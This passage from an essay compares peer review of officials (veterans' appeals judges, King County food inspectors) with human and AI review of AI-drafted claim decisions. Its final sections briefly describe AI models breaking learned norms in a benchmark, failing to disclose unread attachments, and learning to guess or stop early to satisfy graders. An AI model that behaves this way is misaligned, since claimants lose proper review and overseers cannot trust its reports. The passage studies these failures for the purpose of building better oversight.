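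The comparison would not show a benefit if the chance of a review made judges more careful with all their drafts, because reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together. But the court was still sending back most of the decisions that veterans appealed, so any such improvement had left serious problems.

### Inspectors who compared notes

Review worked better in a trial among food-safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. Daniel Ho, a law professor who worked on both studies of the veterans' Board, designed the trial with Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme. Ho's *Does peer review work?* (2017) gives many examples of why agencies might want peer review. Among New York immigration judges with more than a hundred asylum cases, one granted asylum in 6 percent of cases and another in 91 percent. In a study of 40 nuclear safety inspectors, some detected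 under 10 percent of violations and others over 60 percent.

In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, Ho and Elias (2019) describe randomly assigning half of the county's inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, and each scored the violations separately before comparing results.

The paired inspectors cited major violations differently in 60 percent of inspections, even though they saw identical conditions and agreed about the food's risks. One inspector, quoted on the regulation blog Notice & Comment, said they had thought they knew the code and that comparing assessments was a "wake-up call". The county used the disagreements to decide which rules needed clearer guidance and more training.

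The researchers then compared over 28,000 inspections the two groups had carried out independently. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17 to 19 percent more violations. Ho and Elias told Stanford Lawyer that it also made inspectors more consistent, because the increase came from those who had been reluctant to cite violations.

| | Board of Veterans' Appeals | King County |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A separate team of attorneys | Fellow inspectors |
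| What they looked for | Legal errors, counted very leniently | Any difference in scoring |
| What chance determined | Which drafts the team reviewed | Which inspectors took part |
| What researchers measured | Appeals and court results in the same cases | Violations found in independent inspections |
| Effect | None of any note | 17 to 19 percent more violations |

King County's method probably worked better because the inspectors didn't have to prove that anyone had made an indisputable error. They could learn from any disagreement and apply the lesson at the next restaurant. They also had no published accuracy rate to protect.

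But the veterans' study measured whether reviewed cases turned out better, while the King County trial measured whether inspectors worked differently on their own. The Board's memos may have taught some judges lessons that helped in later cases, which the veterans' study would have missed. More citations also do not necessarily mean safer food, and substantial differences between inspectors remained.

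Peer review one day a week takes up a fifth of an inspector's working time, which an office with a backlog may be unwilling to spare. The county later extended peer review to all its inspectors, but only monthly or bimonthly, and the trial doesn't show whether that is often enough.

The county also introduced public ratings for restaurants. Ho and Elias found that in the first 18 months the ratings had no appreciable effect on illness, but inspectors cited fewer critical violations. The inspectors seem to have become stricter when they compared their judgments with a colleague's and more lenient when a citation could lower a restaurant's public rating. Similarly, recording a fault at the veterans' Board lowered the published accuracy rate.

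### Can officials watch themselves?

Reviewers see only a fraction of decisions, so a lot depends on how officials behave when nobody is checking. Lipsky understands why people put their hopes in professionalism. If managers can't dictate how officials use their discretion, the officials have to monitor themselves. Many of them also chose the job because they wanted to serve people.

Lipsky doubts, however, that these jobs would improve if they became more like medicine or law. Doctors and lawyers are supposed to put the client first, but he cites studies in which they sought out higher-status clients and did little for poor people. Professionals answer only to colleagues, who rarely criticise each other. Most work alone, and asking for help can look like an admission of incompetence. New recruits soon learn from the workplace which of their ideals are acceptable. He observes that police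 officers don't tolerate a partner's weaknesses, because their own safety depends on the partner, whereas building inspectors may put up with a poor colleague for a long time.

Lipsky proposes combining peer review with peer support. Hospitals hold inquiries after deaths, and some police departments do so whenever an officer draws a weapon, but staff are defensive at these inquiries because so much is at stake. He would have staff discuss ordinary cases every week, with everyone taking a turn. He would also make a group of staff jointly responsible for its clients, since officials who answer only for their own caseloads compete to keep them small. Clients would help define good practice, so that colleagues don't judge one another by standards that only they care about.

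The King County trial supports the part of this proposal about discussing routine work with colleagues. It didn't test shared caseloads or include restaurant customers in the reviews.

Zacka puts more weight on disagreement among colleagues. He thinks officials can resist becoming indifferent, punitive or overly protective if they learn to regulate how much pressure they face. They need to shift between attitudes as the situation changes, because no single character trait suits every client. But he doesn't expect self-discipline to be enough, because officials depend on the people around them to keep their outlook balanced.

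Colleagues with different outlooks can help one another notice things they would otherwise miss. When Zacka was a receptionist, his colleagues gave him considerably different advice, and he had to decide whom to listen to. He wants managers to preserve this variety by sending conflicting signals. A manager might praise one caseworker for clearing the queue and another for spending an hour with a frightened client. But if the signals conflict too strongly, officials can't act with integrity whatever they do.

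Peer review could reduce the variety that Zacka values. It made King County's inspectors more alike, which helps when they are deciding whether a kitchen has broken the food code, but it would be more worrying if caseworkers came to agree about which clients deserve patience. An office may therefore want its staff to apply the rules consistently while still differing in what they notice. Zacka's fieldwork makes his account plausible, but it can't show how much a varied group of colleagues affects clients.

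### Reviewing an AI system

An office can rerun an AI system on claims it has already closed, which it can't do with an official. It can also check far more of those claims. If a thorough check takes a person half an hour, checking 748 claims would take more than nine weeks of full-time work. An AI reviewer could check them for about $1,500, at $2 a claim.

However, a model used as a reviewer may share the system's faults, just as the models in the riddle experiment shared a weakness. Two copies of one model may agree and both be wrong, so people who know the rules should check some of the claims on which all the models agree.

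The King County method could help here too. The office could have a model and an official decide the same claims separately, then look for instructions they interpreted differently. A reviewer who sees the draft decision first may look for reasons to accept it. Deciding claims separately takes more work than reading a draft, so the office might do it only for a random sample.

Learning from the review is less straightforward for an AI system. An inspector who discovers that her colleagues cite a fault she has been ignoring can start citing it the next day. A deployed model usually keeps handling claims the same way until someone changes its instructions or retrains it. If reviewers only correct individual files, the error will continue. Changing the instructions affects every later claim at once, which no training session for inspectors could do. Because a bad change spreads as fast as a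 good one, the office should rerun old claims with any new instructions before adopting them.

### When the reviewer is overloaded

Many governments rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for this, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. In Canada, a person must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system.

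Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them. He thinks the policies can even do harm, by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and its supplier blame a frontline employee for the errors.

An overloaded reviewer has the same reason to take shortcuts as an overloaded official. To reject an AI system's draft, she has to read the file and explain what is wrong, while approving it may take only a click. Approval is then the easy default, as granting a patent is for a patent examiner.

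Suppose a reviewer has 400 minutes a day and the system produces 200 drafts, of which 20 contain an error. She can spend two minutes on each draft, which might catch 10 percent of the errors, or 2 of the 20. Or she can spend eight minutes on each of 50 drafts chosen at random. If she catches 80 percent of the errors in those, she will find 4 on average, and the office can estimate how many the other 150 drafts contain. A policy that requires a person to approve every decision rules out the better method and lets the office tell all 200 claimants that a person reviewed their case.

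Green's criticism concerns people checking each decision as the algorithm makes it, so it doesn't count against random checks of closed cases. His examples are also mainly prediction tools, such as risk scores for defendants. A language model's draft can cite particular documents, which makes some errors easier for the reviewer to find but also gives her more to read.

Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it. One way to get that evidence is to plant known errors among the drafts. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, she is probably catching about 60 percent of similar real ones. If she also reports 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, of which she missed about 20. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the agency must remove them before the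 decisions go out.

The office could then double the reviewer's queue and plant another 20 errors. If she now catches only 6, the system's output has overwhelmed her, and she is now the one taking shortcuts. The same test works for an AI reviewer with a limited budget. Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, as the Claude Code bug showed.

### Can developers train professional norms into a model?

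AI developers also try to give their models something like professional ethics. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave.

Lipsky's doubts about doctors and lawyers also apply to AI models, because a model can learn a norm and still break it. Models did this in the benchmark that included the clinical trial, and their behavior varied with the setting, as it does among Lipsky's new recruits.

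Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, broke the rules far less often than others in that benchmark. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that training on norms caused the difference.

To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learns to disclose what it has not checked. Both copies would then process the same claims, once with a generous budget and once with a tight one. Suppose that on the tight budget both copies leave an attachment unread in 40 percent of claims. The copy without disclosure training discloses this in one of every eight such claims, and the other copy in seven of every eight. The norm has not made the model more thorough, but it lets most of the affected claimants ask for a proper review. If the copy with disclosure training discloses a smaller share of its unread attachments as the budget shrinks,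 the norm weakens under pressure.

The rest of the training has to support the norm. If a grader gives "I did not finish" the same zero as a wrong answer, it rewards guessing, whatever the developer has written about honesty. Lipsky wanted officials to be able to ask for help without endangering their reputations. For a model, the equivalent is a grader that scores an honest report of unfinished work above a bluff. The grader must score finished work higher still, or the model could learn to stop early and report that it had stopped. The report also has to name what the model left undone, since "I may have missed something" is true of almost any claim.
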